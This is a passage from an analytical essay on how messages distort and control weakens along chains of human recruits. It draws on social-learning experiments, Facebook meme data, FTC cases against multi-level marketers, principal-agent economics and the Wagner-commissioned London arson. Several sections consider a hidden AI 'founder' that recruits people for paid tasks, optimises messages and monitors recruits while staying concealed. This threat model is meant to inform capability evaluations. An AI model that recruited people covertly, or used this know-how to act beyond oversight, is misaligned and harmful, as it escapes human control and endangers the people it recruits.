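People are poor at allowing for sources that depend on each other. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (2024) reports three experiments in which most participants' inferences were best described by a rule that ignores this dependence, though the results also suggest that groups can do surprisingly well with that rule. Even a careful recruit would struggle to account for the dependence, because retelling hides where a message came from. In experiments reported in *It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020),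 participants who heard a rumour from a friend who had it from another friend tended to pass it on as coming from "a friend". After a few such retellings, nobody can tell whether three versions of a message came from three people or one.

### When errors lean the same way

The calculations for yes-or-no messages so far assume that "on" turns into "off" as often as "off" turns into "on", which is unlikely among people. Volunteers who have cleared their Saturday want the clean-up to happen, so they will probably turn "off" into "on" more often than the reverse. Allport and Postman's participants similarly reshaped their descriptions of pictures to fit what they expected.

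Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, allow the two error rates to differ. Suppose recruiters turn "off" into "on" 15% of the time and "on" into "off" 5% of the time. If the founder cancels the clean-up, 37% of the third generation hear that it is on, as do most recruits from the fifth generation onwards. In the long run, 75% hear "on" whatever the founder said, because that figure depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. This happens even if both versions spread equally fast.

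A recruit who knew both error rates exactly could correct for them. Ten links from the founder, he should expect 67% of messages to read "on" if she cancelled and 78% if she did not. With messages from enough separate chains, he could tell whether she had cancelled. The number of chains he needs grows exponentially with distance. At these error rates, each extra link multiplies it by about 1.6, or by 2.2 if 30% of recruiters also fail to pass anything on.

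In practice nobody knows the error rates exactly, and Jackson and colleagues prove that even slight uncertainty about their ratio prevents people far down a long chain from learning the original message. Suppose that 67% of the messages reaching a recruit ten links from the founder say "on". The founder may have cancelled, if each link changes "off" to "on" 15% of the time and "on" to "off" 5% of the time, but she may equally have confirmed, if those rates are 12.6% and 7.4%. At 20 links, rates of 14.8% and 5.2% would be enough to make a confirmation look like a cancellation at the original rates. Listening to more people does not help, because it only measures the 67% more precisely.

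Short chains are much safer. If the founder had confirmed the clean-up, at least 51% of messages would still say "on" after three links, whatever the two error rates, provided they add up to 20%. A recruit who found that only 37% did could conclude that she had cancelled. Recruits who compare messages therefore have a real chance of understanding the founder if the movement stops at the third generation. They have no such chance at 20 generations unless she can reach them some other way.

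One remedy is to cap the number of times people can relay a message. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022), in *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth*, show that this raises the proportion of true messages in circulation, without anybody having to check which are true. When a platform cannot track relays, limiting how many people each user can forward to also helps. But these policies were meant for messaging platforms, where fewer messages may be acceptable. A founder who stops her recruits from passing on instructions needs another way to instruct the people they bring in.

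The founder could also reduce errors by telling more people at the start. *Multi-strain spreading dynamics under arbitrary transmission kernels* (Kumar, Laber and colleagues, 2026) models a message spreading through a fixed population in which everyone keeps the first version they hear. With *e* = 0.1 in both directions, its solution implies that 63% of people end up with the right answer if the founder tells one person in a thousand, 70% if she tells one in a hundred, and 82% if she tells one in ten. Accuracy was lower in networks where each person had fewer contacts. An AI able to hold many conversations at once could start with a larger share of the population than most human founders, which would shorten the chains without making any recruit copy the message more accurately.

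### When some links are better than others

Links also differ in accuracy, as the heavy early losses in the triclosan chains suggest. Eriksson and Coultas estimated that a person's first telling of a story tended to be more faithful than the second. They also found that errors in the two tellings were not independent, so a recruiter who gets the message wrong for one friend may well get it wrong for the next.

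Careful people may also recruit careful people. Suppose that a movement has equally large branches, and that half of them pass on the rule about fences with probability 0.99 at every link and the other half with probability 0.81. In the tenth generation, 90% of people in the careful branches and 12% in the careless ones would know the rule, or 51% overall. An evaluator who measured one link and extrapolated from the average of 0.9 would predict only 35%. That estimate would be too pessimistic about the movement as a whole, and the evaluator would miss that some branches had mostly lost the rule.

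Writing should reduce copying errors, but people edit what they forward. The 2022 paper by Jackson and colleagues cites a study of online memes in which users posted one meme more than 470,000 times and changed it about 11% of the time, producing over 100,000 variants. At that rate, only 31% of copies would be unaltered after ten links. Many of the changes may have been harmless, since people are more likely to add a joke to a meme than to change a meeting time. An AI's recruits could forward its exact words, but they could also try to improve them.

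## Why exaggerated versions can outgrow accurate ones

In the calculations so far, every recruiter brought in the same number of people, whichever version of the message they told. In practice, some versions attract more people than others. One of the river founder's friends tells people, correctly, that a count of the bags might persuade the council to pay for bins. Another tells them that the council has already agreed. If more people join because of the second version and then repeat it to their own friends, it can become the most common version, even though hardly anybody changes what they heard.

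Even if nobody intends it, this kind of selection happens whenever versions of the message differ, some attract more recruits than others, and recruits tend to repeat the version that persuaded them. Natural selection in biology depends on the same conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose that a recruiter who tells the accurate version brings in two people and one who exaggerates brings in three. One in ten people who hear the accurate version starts to exaggerate it, and everyone who hears the exaggerated version repeats it. The founder tells the accurate version.

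On average, the second generation then contains 3.24 accurate recruits and 0.96 exaggerators. The accurate recruits bring in 6.48 people, of whom 0.65 exaggerate, and the exaggerators bring in another 2.88. Exaggerators make up 3.53 of the 9.36 people in the third generation, or 38%, and 77% of the sixth generation. If everyone had recruited two people, copying error alone would have made these shares 27% and 47%.

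In the sixth generation, only 2.5% of recruits heard the accurate version and turned it into the exaggerated one. The other exaggerators repeated exactly what their recruiters had told them. An evaluator who compared each recruit's version with the recruiter's would find that 97.5% had copied the message faithfully, but would miss that three quarters of them had it wrong. Detecting the error requires comparing each recruit's version with what the founder said.

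### The Price equation

George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, found a general way to separate the two causes of such a change. In words, the change in a population's average from one generation to the next is the part due to differences in recruiting success plus the part due to changes made in copying. In symbols:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

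Here *z* is 1 for an exaggerator and 0 for an accurate recruit, so its average *z̄* is the share who exaggerate. The number of people someone recruits is *w*, and its average is *w̄*. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive when exaggerators recruit more people than accurate recruits do, and zero when the two groups recruit equally on average. Each recruiter's Δ*z* is the average *z* of her recruits minus her own, and E is the average over all recruiters.

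In the second generation of the example, the share who exaggerate (*z̄*) is 0.229 and the average number of recruits per person (*w̄*) is 2.229. With only two versions, the covariance is the share who exaggerate times the share who do not times the difference in recruits, or 0.229 × 0.771 × 1 = 0.176. Dividing by *w̄* gives 0.079. For the copying part, the 77.1% who are accurate each recruit two people, a tenth of whom change the message, which gives 0.771 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.154, or 0.069 after dividing by *w̄*. The share who exaggerate therefore rises by 14.8 percentage points in the third generation, 7.9 from recruiting success and 6.9 from copying.

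| Generation | Share who exaggerate | Points added by recruiting success | Points added by copying | Share if everyone recruited two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 10.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 23% | 4.3 | 8.6 | 19% |
| 3 | 38% | 7.9 | 6.9 | 27% |
| 4 | 53% | 9.9 | 5.2 | 34% |
| 5 | 66% | 9.9 | 3.7 | 41% |
| 6 | 77% | 8.4 | 2.5 | 47% |

Copying errors cause most of the distortion in the first two generations. Later, most of it arises because exaggerated versions attract more recruits than accurate ones. Training recruits to repeat the message accurately therefore addresses the main cause at first, but a shrinking share of the problem after the second generation.

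Only recruiting success relative to the average matters, because both parts of the equation divide by that average. If exaggerators recruit 0.9 people each and everyone else recruits 0.6, the exaggerators take over as quickly as in the example, even though the movement as a whole is dying out.

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict anything without numbers, and those in the example are invented. The example's most pessimistic assumption is that nobody returns to the accurate version. If one in ten of an exaggerator's recruits did, the exaggerators' share would level off at 76%, or at 50% if they also had no recruiting advantage.

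### Competing versions on Facebook

The richest field data on competing versions come from Facebook. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic, Lento and colleagues traced 4,087 memes that users posted more than 460 million times between April 2009 and October 2011. Facebook had no share button then, so people copied a friend's text, pasted it into their own status and sometimes edited it. The researchers matched each post to the most similar earlier post by one of the user's friends. The memes included the one mentioned earlier that people changed in 11% of copies, which began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care".

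Selection was not needed to explain most of the pattern. The researchers compared the memes with the Yule process, a model in which every posted copy is equally likely to attract another copy and a fixed share of copies contain a change. Some versions still become far more common than others in this model because early ones have longer to multiply. The model closely matched how unevenly popularity was spread across the real versions. Popularity is therefore weak evidence that people prefer a version, and an evaluator who finds most recruits repeating an exaggeration would still need to check whether it recruits better or just started sooner.

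Some wordings seemed to have an advantage. Within the same meme, versions containing "paste if you agree" were on average 2.84 times as common as versions without it. In 144 memes, someone had added a taunt like "95% of you won't copy this, but 5% will". Those versions averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. In 102 of the 144, the person who introduced the taunt had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had.

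Such phrases are requests to copy the message and have nothing to do with health care or any other subject. Versions with effective requests are copied more. The same pressure might act on spiral personas, chatbot characters that some users spread by posting prompts for others to try. But Adamic and colleagues' comparison doesn't prove that the phrases caused the copying, since the people who add them may also have more friends. The researchers also did not score whether the successful versions were less true, so their results support the idea that wording affects success without showing that exaggerated versions do better.

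Altered versions sometimes spread less than accurate ones. When people accidentally copied the labels of Facebook's buttons along with the text, the garbled versions were only a quarter as popular as clean ones. Selection can remove errors that readers notice at a glance, but a false promise about the council is harder to spot because it looks as tidy as a true one.

The health care meme's political slant also reversed. People who posted the original leaned liberal, averaging −0.87 on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative). A version about beer averaged 0.22. Versions attacking government health care or taxes averaged between 0.88 and 0.97, so the meme reached conservatives largely through versions that opposed the policy the original supported. A founder who only counted posts would have seen the growth but missed this reversal. Across all the memes, how often people changed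 the text was almost unrelated to how many copies the meme reached, so a movement's size is weak evidence of its message fidelity.

*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that users can now share a post exactly. This prevents copying errors, but people still choose which version to share, so selection can start from a single exaggerated rewrite.

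### Chain letters

Chain letters offer a reward for copying them and often threaten a punishment for failing to. One of the Facebook memes promised the best day of your life to anyone who pasted it to ten events, and another threatened a night visit from a murdered girl. In October 2011 somebody pasted the two together. People made more than 300 copies of the combination, and some tried to smooth the transition between the two parts.

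A chain-letter petition records who passed it on, because each signer adds a name to the list before forwarding it. Two copies that share their first 50 names and differ afterwards probably separated after the fiftieth signer. *Summarizing Diverging String Sequences, with Applications to Chain-Letter Petitions* (2020) describes how to rebuild the whole tree of copies from such lists. This is hard only because people make mistakes that alter the names, so a program has to decide whether two similar entries are the same person. Other researchers have traced the descent of paper chain letters from changes in the wording.

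An evaluator could use both kinds of record. The names would show how many people each recruiter brought in, and the wording would show which version they heard, which is all the evaluator needs to apply the Price equation. But the evaluator would have to watch for missing branches. A study of an anti-war email petition found a tree with an unusual shape, and later researchers suggested, as one explanation, that so few of the emails had come to light. Exaggerated versions that recruited nobody leave few copies to find, so a collection of surviving copies could make exaggeration look more successful than it is.

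### Recruiters who earn more by recruiting

Distributors in multi-level marketing companies sell products and recruit other distributors, and a distributor's income can depend on what everybody in her "downline" (her recruits, their recruits and so on) buys and sells. She profits from whichever version of the pitch brings people in, and has a reason to teach it to her recruits, who will profit from it in turn.

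The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, brought several cases over such claims in 2026. In April it sued Stormy Wellington, who had reached the highest rank at Total Life Changes before moving to another company, Farmasi. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that Wellington promised Farmasi recruits "no less than six figures", though fewer than 1% of the company's active participants earned that much. At Total Life Changes, 76.8% of the 30,119 active participants earned nothing in 2023, and 0.4% earned more than $5,000.

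The complaint also describes how such claims pass down a chain. In an August 2025 video, Wellington allegedly told distributors to concentrate on recruiting and gave them a call script with claims about 60 new millionaires and an extra six or seven figures. She had made similar promises at her previous company.

Some exaggeration starts with the company itself. On the same day, the FTC filed another *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), this one against Forever Living, which sells aloe products. Nearly 77% of its roughly 23,000 US distributors received no income from the company in 2024. The company's guidance prohibited exaggerated income claims, but according to the complaint, it held up as role models several distributors who made misleading claims in public. One of them said on the company's podcast that they had solutions for "every health challenge", as well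 as for money and job problems.

A Forever Living training video described every distributor recruiting five more. At that rate, one person's downline would pass 24,000 people in the seventh generation. The company had roughly that many active distributors in the United States, and the number had stayed fairly steady for five years. Distributors who repeated this pitch were copying their founder accurately. When the people a founder rewards act against her rules, recruits have good reason to copy those people, and an evaluator needs to decide whether the rules or the rewarded behavior counts as the message.

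Exaggeration can also enter in the middle of a recruitment chain. *FTC Takes Decisive Action Against Amway* (2026), an article by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, describes a case against Amway and two training organisations that work with its distributors. Groups affiliated with Amway allegedly presented the business as a chance to earn $40,000 a year. But the median bonus in 2023 was $139 before expenses, and about 0.7% of distributors received $40,000 or more. The training groups allegedly told recruits to buy a set amount of Amway products every month and to teach their own recruits to do the same. Under a proposed settlement, the defendants will pay $225 million, the most the FTC has ever recovered from a multi-level marketing company.

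These cases make it plausible that recruits inherit their recruiter's version of the message, but they don't measure how much better exaggerated versions recruit. The FTC sues people who exaggerate, so its cases include no comparable group of honest distributors. Charm, hard work or joining early may also help explain why someone recruits thousands of people. To estimate the advantage of exaggeration, a researcher would need to compare similar distributors who told different versions, or assign the versions at random.

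### Rules and monitoring

Deceptive income claims are already illegal, but in January 2025 the FTC proposed a rule, *Deceptive or Unfair Earnings Claims; Earnings Claim Rule Regarding Multi-Level Marketing*, that would prohibit misleading or unsubstantiated earnings claims. Companies would need written evidence for each claim and would have to show it to consumers on request, according to Direct Selling News (2025), an industry publication. The rule would also let the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties. Faye and Zhang (2026), in *FTC Financial Deception Enforcement and Rulemaking Post-AMG Capital*, explain that a 2021 Supreme Court decision stopped the FTC from recovering money under the legal provision it used against Wellington and Forever Living.

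The proposal is still pending after a change of leadership at the FTC. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented from it in 2025, mainly over the timing. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published in August, still listed it among current rulemakings.

Industry groups think the rule goes too far. Direct Selling News objects that the rule would hold these companies to a higher standard than other businesses. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Gum (2026) argues that leading firms have already invested in monitoring, compliance systems and standard disclosures, and that the FTC should pursue bad actors under existing law. She also cites an economic analysis in which the rule's costs exceed its benefits.

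Gum gives no figure for how much exaggeration the monitoring catches. An earlier article in the Direct Selling Association's journal was less hopeful, saying that companies will "never be able to wholly prevent distributors from making improper claims". Truth in Advertising (2021) quoted it in a letter urging the FTC to act on false health claims as well as income claims. Both could be right, because monitoring can change which version spreads faster without catching everyone who exaggerates.

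### When accuracy can win

In the worked example, each accurate recruiter brings in 1.8 people who stay accurate. Accurate recruits can keep a lasting share of the movement only if each exaggerator brings in fewer than 1.8 people who go on to recruit with the exaggerated version. Since each exaggerator brings in three people, more than 40% of those recruits would have to quit or lose their membership before recruiting anyone.

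If half did, each exaggerator would leave 1.5 successors, and exaggerators would settle at 40% of the people who stayed. The general formula for this share is *am* / (*a* − *b*), where *a* is the number of people an accurate recruiter brings in, *m* is the share of them who start exaggerating, and *b* is the number of successors an exaggerator leaves. Here that is 0.2 / 0.5. The formula holds when *b* is below *a*(1 − *m*). Above that, the accurate version's share falls towards zero.

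Disappointment limits exaggeration only if it comes early enough to affect recruiting. The FTC alleges that most Amway distributors eventually gave up, but someone who brings in three people during an enthusiastic first month and leaves in the sixth has already spread the message. Forever Living's training even told distributors that the income would still be worthwhile if half of a 50-person downline quit. The river founder's friends and their friends do all their recruiting in the week before the clean-up, so nobody can discover that the council has promised nothing until recruiting is over. If she ran a clean-up every month, volunteers would find out on the first Saturday that a promise of free lunch was false, and the people who made it might struggle to recruit for the next one.

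Letting recruits check a claim is not enough. The figures that contradicted Wellington's promises were on the companies' websites. In September 2024, FTC staff published a review of 70 income disclosures from direct sellers. The review discussed how the companies presented distributors' costs, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Examining the FTC's Stance on Representations of Business Expenses*. Income figures can mislead too. The chart in Forever Living's latest disclosure covers only the 30.7% of distributors who received any payment. Readers have to work out for themselves that the top tenth of that chart, with median earnings of about $3,525, is the top 3% of all distributors. A check will probably affect recruitment only if people see it before they join and understand it without arithmetic.

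Recruiters may also be more careful about what they tell people they will keep meeting. A man who recruits his running club with a false story has to face them every week, whereas someone who recruits strangers online can move on to a new audience. A founder could strengthen the motive to be accurate by rewarding recruiters for what their recruits understand instead of for the number of recruits.

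An AI founder's human recruits would be subject to the same selection, and the AI could speed it up. If it tried a thousand versions of its message and kept the one that signed up the most people, it might settle on an exaggeration before any recruit had retold the message. Scoring the versions by what recruits believed and did a month later would favour accuracy more, but growth would be slower.

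## Why recruits who understand an instruction may not follow it

Even if every recruit hears the accurate version of the message and remembers all of it, the running club will still half-fill its bags because it wants to win, and the river founder will find out only if somebody looks inside. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the founder) relies on an agent (the recruit) who wants something slightly different and whose conduct she cannot fully observe.

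The half-filled bags are an example of hidden action. The founder sees a count, which depends on how much rubbish there was as well as how hard people worked, so a low number doesn't prove that anyone was lazy. Recruits may also have hidden information. A man who knows his stretch of bank is thick with rubbish can describe it as nearly clean, promise five bags, and go home at noon. If the founder demands ten bags from everyone, the people whose stretches really are nearly clean will give up.

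### Every recruiter is also a principal

The founder's friend is both her agent and the principal of the people he brings. She depends on him to choose suitable recruits, tell them what she wants and notice when they don't do it, and she can't watch him do any of this. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of economic models of organisations, describes how this problem repeats. An owner who can't watch everyone hires supervisors, but supervising takes effort too, so somebody has to watch the supervisors.

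Supervisors may also side with the people they supervise. In economist Jean Tirole's 1986 model, a supervisor sometimes finds proof that a worker had an easy task. The worker earns more if the proof stays hidden, and can share the gain with the supervisor. The owner can make disclosure worthwhile by rewarding the supervisor for it and by cutting the worker's bonus, which reduces the gain from hiding the proof. However, a smaller bonus also means the worker puts in less effort. The problem is probably worse in a chain of friends, where nobody needs a bribe. The man who recruited the running club may keep quiet about the bags because he runs with its members every week.

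Mookherjee sets out conditions under which an owner who deals only with a middleman does as well as one who deals with everybody. The owner must make her agreement with the middleman before he talks to his own people. She must see the overall result, and either what he pays them or what he contributes himself. He must be willing and able to bear a loss, and he must not make secret deals with the people below him. Few recruiters in a volunteer movement would meet these conditions, and fewer still in a secret one.

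### Williamson's model of control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled how losses of control add up as a firm grows. Each superior gets only a fraction *a* of what they intend from each subordinate. Every boss has *s* subordinates, and there are *n* tiers of people including the owner. Only the bottom tier produces anything, and its output is

(*as*)ⁿ⁻¹

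Here *s*ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of production workers and *a*ⁿ⁻¹ is the fraction of the owner's intentions that reaches them. The same arithmetic applies to a detail that people lose in retelling, and Williamson cited experiments on retelling as a reason to expect such losses. The model does not explain what determines *a*. In the model, shirking and misunderstanding reduce output in the same way.

Suppose every boss has five subordinates and earns twice as much as each of them. A production worker earns 1 and would bring in 3 if they did everything the owner intended. The table shows the firm's profit after all wages, including the owner's.

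| Tiers, including the owner | Production workers | Profit if 80% survives each step | Profit if 90% survives each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 9 | 22 |
| 4 | 125 | −11 | 70 |
| 5 | 625 | −263 | 199 |
| 6 | 3,125 | −2,115 | 349 |
| 7 | 15,625 | −13,711 | −1,088 |

If each person carries out 80% of the intentions of the person above, the firm does best with 25 production workers, compared with 3,125 at 90%. A modest improvement at each level can therefore greatly increase how large an organisation can usefully become.

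If each river recruit does 80% of what their recruiter intends, the 39 recruits achieve as much as 22 perfectly faithful ones. More than half of that comes from the third generation, even though each of its members is only 51% faithful. Because volunteers draw no wages and recruits in every generation do some of the work, adding another generation seems to get more done at no cost.

Misdirected effort can do damage, as when recruits annoy the farmers or spoil the count. Suppose that an hour of misdirected work harms the founder as much as an hour of proper work helps her. The first three generations are worth five faithful recruits to her instead of 22. Adding a fourth generation of 81 people, 41% of them faithful, would leave her about ten faithful recruits worse off than if she had recruited nobody.

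### Supervision and pay

Later economists objected that *a* is not a fixed human trait. An owner can raise it by checking more often or paying more, so the question is how much that costs.

Mookherjee describes a 1978 model by Calvo and Wellisz in which control loss need not build up. Each worker has some chance of being checked. Those who are checked receive pay only for the time they worked, and the rest receive full pay. An owner who watches too many people checks each of them too rarely, and they slack off. If she hires supervisors instead, she can check them as often as she used to check workers, and they can check their own subordinates equally often. Everyone then faces the same risk for the same pay and works equally hard, however many tiers are above them. If the smallest version of the firm is profitable enough, the owner can keep increasing profit by adding tiers.

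The result depends on visits being unannounced, because people who know when someone will be watching work only then. Getting the 27 river recruits in the third generation to work for an hour each would then take 27 hours of watching. The second generation would do that watching only while someone watched them, which would take another 27 hours, and so on up to the founder, who doesn't have that much time. Unannounced visits remove this limit because one visitor can keep several people working.

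Qian's *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (1994) combined this approach with Williamson's. In a version where anyone found shirking loses all their pay, the wage must be high enough that the risk of losing it outweighs the effort saved. Suppose a recruit would put the effort of a day's work at £40. If the recruiter checks one person in three, the wage must be at least £120. If the recruiter checks one in ten, it must be at least £400, so light supervision is expensive even when it prevents shirking.

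Qian also assumed that slack effort by anyone in the middle reduces the value of everything produced below them. If nobody can be induced to give full effort, these losses multiply and the firm's size is limited again. In the best arrangement for the owner, effort and pay both fall with each tier down. Mookherjee objects that the model gives no reason why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its influence on how hard subordinates work. In a recruitment chain, it matters because the recruiter also carries the message, and a careless recruiter can send hard-working recruits to the wrong riverbank, where they are of little use to the founder.

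Both models assume that supervisors report truthfully. When supervisors may collude, whether a firm's size is limited depends on who checks their reports. Mookherjee cites one example in which collusion limits the size of a firm, and another in which supervisors with overlapping territories remove that limit by checking each other's reports. The river founder could easily copy the second arrangement by asking each group to count a neighbouring group's bags.

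### The people who come forward

Founders usually have to choose recruits from those who volunteer, and volunteers can differ from the founder because of their reasons for joining.

Political campaigns are a good place to study this because candidates usually want a moderate, carefully chosen message, while their volunteers tend to be enthusiasts. In *Party Activists as Campaign Advertisers*, Enos and Hersh (2015) treated canvassing as a principal-agent problem and surveyed workers in Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, with the campaign's cooperation. The campaign reportedly had 2.3 million volunteers, and observers widely considered it the best at contacting voters directly. Even so, the workers who spoke to swing voters tended to hold more extreme views than those voters, care about different issues, and misjudge what the voters cared about.

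The volunteers may still have followed instructions, since someone can hold extreme views and read a moderate script aloud. A survey of volunteers can measure how tempted they were to depart from the script, but not how often they did or how much harm that did. It therefore can't establish that some volunteers hurt the campaign, although Pacific Standard's *When Campaign Volunteers Do More Harm Than Good* presents the research as evidence that they did. The magazine also notes that knocking on doors is about the most effective form of campaigning known, so a campaign may be better off with volunteers who depart from the script than with no volunteers.

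*Campaign Principal-Agent Problems* (Chewning, Green and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting trade-off for campaigns. Moderate volunteers are less likely to substitute their own message for the candidate's, but the volunteers willing to work long hours may be those with stronger views. The river founder would face the same choice between a neighbour who comes once and does exactly as she asks and an environmentalist who comes every week but climbs fences.

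Selection can also repeat with each generation of recruits. If enthusiasts recruit their most enthusiastic friends, the third generation may be further from the founder's views than the first, even though nobody has changed their mind. A founder who screens only her own recruits would miss this.

### Failures among loyal recruits

People can fail to follow an instruction even when they have no conflict of interest. In Shattuck's experiment, company commanders matched their battalion commanders' intent only about half the time, though they had no apparent reason to want anything different.

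Some commanders misread the information they had, or chose a manoeuvre they had no time to complete. A few put off acting until they knew more. Others stuck to their assigned mission although events nearby had put the battalion's larger purpose at risk, which defeated the point of the order. In some cases the two levels of command disagreed about the meaning of a standard military term such as "delay". The commanders who succeeded consulted the intent statement, worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, and recognised that they needed to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

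Familiarity did not seem to help. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the study found no link between time served and success. With only 16 officers, it could easily have missed a moderate link. Still, a founder should not count on long acquaintance to replace practice.

If 53% of decisions matched at every link, only 15% would match after three links. That figure is too low for ordinary instructions, but it may be about right when a movement meets an unexpected event and has to act before anyone can reach the founder. These officers needed practice in making decisions under a plan that no longer fitted, and better pay would do little to help them.

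### Secrecy at the expense of control

The river founder can visit her recruits, phone them and keep a list of their names, but a founder hiding from the police can do much less of this.

*The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, argues that leaders of covert groups need control because their followers often want more violence than serves the cause, prefer other targets, or keep some of the money. Leaders can use the same controls as other organizations, such as written reports, receipts, regular contact, and rules about who approves what, but each of these creates a record or a meeting that the police may discover. Leaders who communicate less for safety have to accept more waste and more unwanted attacks. Shapiro expects them to risk more for control when their followers' aims differ greatly from theirs or when a badly chosen attack would lose them support,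 and to risk less when police pressure is severe.

An arson attack in east London shows a chain of recruits working under these conditions. On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse that handled aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation controlled by the Russian state, had commissioned the attack through accounts on the messaging service Telegram. The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) set out who recruited whom.

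| Recruit | Generation | Recruiter | Did he know that night whom the fire was for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | 1 | Wagner's Telegram accounts | Yes |
| Jake Reeves | 2 | Earl | No |
| Nii Mensah | 3 | Reeves | No |
| Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena | 4 | Mensah | No |
| The driver | 5 | Asmena | The jury acquitted him of arson |

Prosecutors accepted that Earl was the only one of the five men convicted of the arson who had known its purpose at the time. Reeves said he had heard online that the target was a "bad person". When he and Mensah later learned the truth, both were willing to discuss further work.

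Money was enough to recruit the defendants, although the sums they described are inconsistent. Earl said he received 5,000 euros. Reeves said he was to get £8,000 for arranging the fire, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. These are their own accounts, but if they are even roughly right, recruiters further down the chain were promising money that nobody above them had supplied.

The clearest evidence that a recruit acted without approval concerns Earl, the first-generation recruit. The BBC's *Why small-time criminals burned a London warehouse for Russia's mercenary group Wagner* reports that the handler had asked him for photographs and video of the site, and that it was on fire four days later. The handler complained that Earl had "rushed into burning these warehouses without my approval", and said that payment was now impossible. The later recruits appear to have done what Earl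 wanted, but when the first recruit departs from the founder's wishes, those who obey him carry the mistake further.

The complaint is somewhat doubtful because it gave the handler an excuse not to pay. The judge put more weight on the quality of the work, saying that Wagner's people had criticised the clumsy attack and apparently refused to pay the full fee. The handler did try to tighten control afterwards by telling Earl to get his approval for the next fire and to tell him the time and place in advance. Such a rule requires more messages, which is the drawback Shapiro describes.

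Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl, so Earl could see more of what his recruits did than the handler could see of what Earl did. This dealt with the problem of hidden action, but the police later recovered the video, according to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). Rose also took a knife, which the judge attributed to Rose's own expectation of trouble, and dropped it at the scene with his DNA on it. Rose was four links from the founder, and his own decision to bring the knife helped to identify the group.

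Wagner gave up control but kept its secrecy. The judge noted that no Russian national had been exposed to discovery or capture, while the five men convicted of the arson received between 7 and 17 years in custody. This is only one case, which the police solved, and chains whose members kept quiet and followed instructions are less likely to reach court.

### Single tasks and long campaigns

Pay may be enough when the founder wants one thing done and can see whether it happened. The men who set the fire didn't need to care about the war or know why that building was the target, and news reports confirmed the result. But according to the handler, the fire came too early and did less damage than Wagner wanted.

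Besides the fire, the handler asked Earl for people who were "our kindred spirit", told him to organise cells across Europe, and suggested that he think of a name for the movement. Earl was a poor choice for this. The judge found that his main motive was greed and that his support for Russia might have been role play. The judge also said that his lack of firm ideology might make him less likely to reoffend.

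His recruits were no more reliable. Reeves said that he had joined in planning a second attack only to string Earl along until he was paid for the first, and the judge accepted that he might have hoped to do so. Ashton Evans, a drug dealer whom Earl approached about the same plan, told police that he was playing along to get a refund on poor-quality cocaine. Evans had an obvious reason to say this after his arrest, and the judge found that he had encouraged Earl and hoped to profit. But the handler could not tell from Earl's messages whether a recruit was committed or pretending.

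Pay also causes problems when the founder can measure only some parts of the work. If the river founder pays by the bag, people will fill bags, or half-fill them, and spend less time keeping an honest record or staying friendly with the farmers. A flat daily sum removes that temptation but gives nobody a reason to work hard. She could tie pay to tests of what recruits know, but the running club would pass any test of the rules, and passing doesn't show that recruits follow them.

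A long campaign therefore needs people who would do much of the work without pay and who can judge what the founder would want when plans change. But committed people bring their own views, as Obama's canvassers did, and may eventually leave for a rival leader.

Much of this applies to an AI founder. Earl took his orders from an online account whose name means "hello bot" in Russian. He could not see who ran it, and nothing he did for it depended on its being human. An AI with money could probably recruit for a single task this way, and its recruits might bring in others who knew nothing about the AI. An AI could also use software to check on far more people than a human founder could, but each check would leave evidence, which is a problem if the AI needs to stay hidden. Evaluators should therefore measure control over single paid tasks separately from control over a long campaign, because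 an AI could manage the first and still be unable to keep control of a movement for a month.

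## How movements split

A long campaign needs committed recruits, but they are also the people best placed to lead part of it away. Suppose the river clean-ups have run every month for a year. The man who brought his running club has recruited a dozen runners, who know the founder only as a name in his messages. They come because he asks them to, and they think the movement exists to keep the river clean. The founder has always seen it as a way to get bins from the council. Everything she has asked for so far fits both purposes, so nobody notices the difference.

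Then she asks everyone to leave one filthy stretch untouched because councillors are coming to see it. The runners are appalled that a river clean-up would leave rubbish in the water. She insists, and the man announces that his group will meet on Sundays instead. The two readings had already diverged, but the movement split only once a dispute exposed the difference and a rival leader organised another group to join.

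The runners understood the request but object to its meaning, so explaining it more clearly could make things worse. An evaluator can therefore tell a schism from a misunderstanding by correcting what recruits believe and seeing whether their conduct changes.

Schism also differs from quitting. *When "we" leave "them"* (2019) divides schism into two parts, a subgroup leaving and the formation of a new group, and reports that support for a schism and a person's intention to leave alone involve different psychological processes. If the runners had quit individually, the founder would have lost a dozen volunteers. Because they formed their own group, she also has a competitor who knows her methods.

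Most arguments within a movement do not split it. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, distinguish infighting among activists from schism and argue that infighting can help a movement settle what it stands for. They also describe two early schisms in the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, in which members left over decisions they fully understood. Conservative members from Ohio left when the organisation decided to support abortion rights, and some of them later formed a rival organisation. Many members with ties to trade unions left when it backed a constitutional amendment on equality, which would have invalidated labour protections the unions had won for women.

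### Who leaves together

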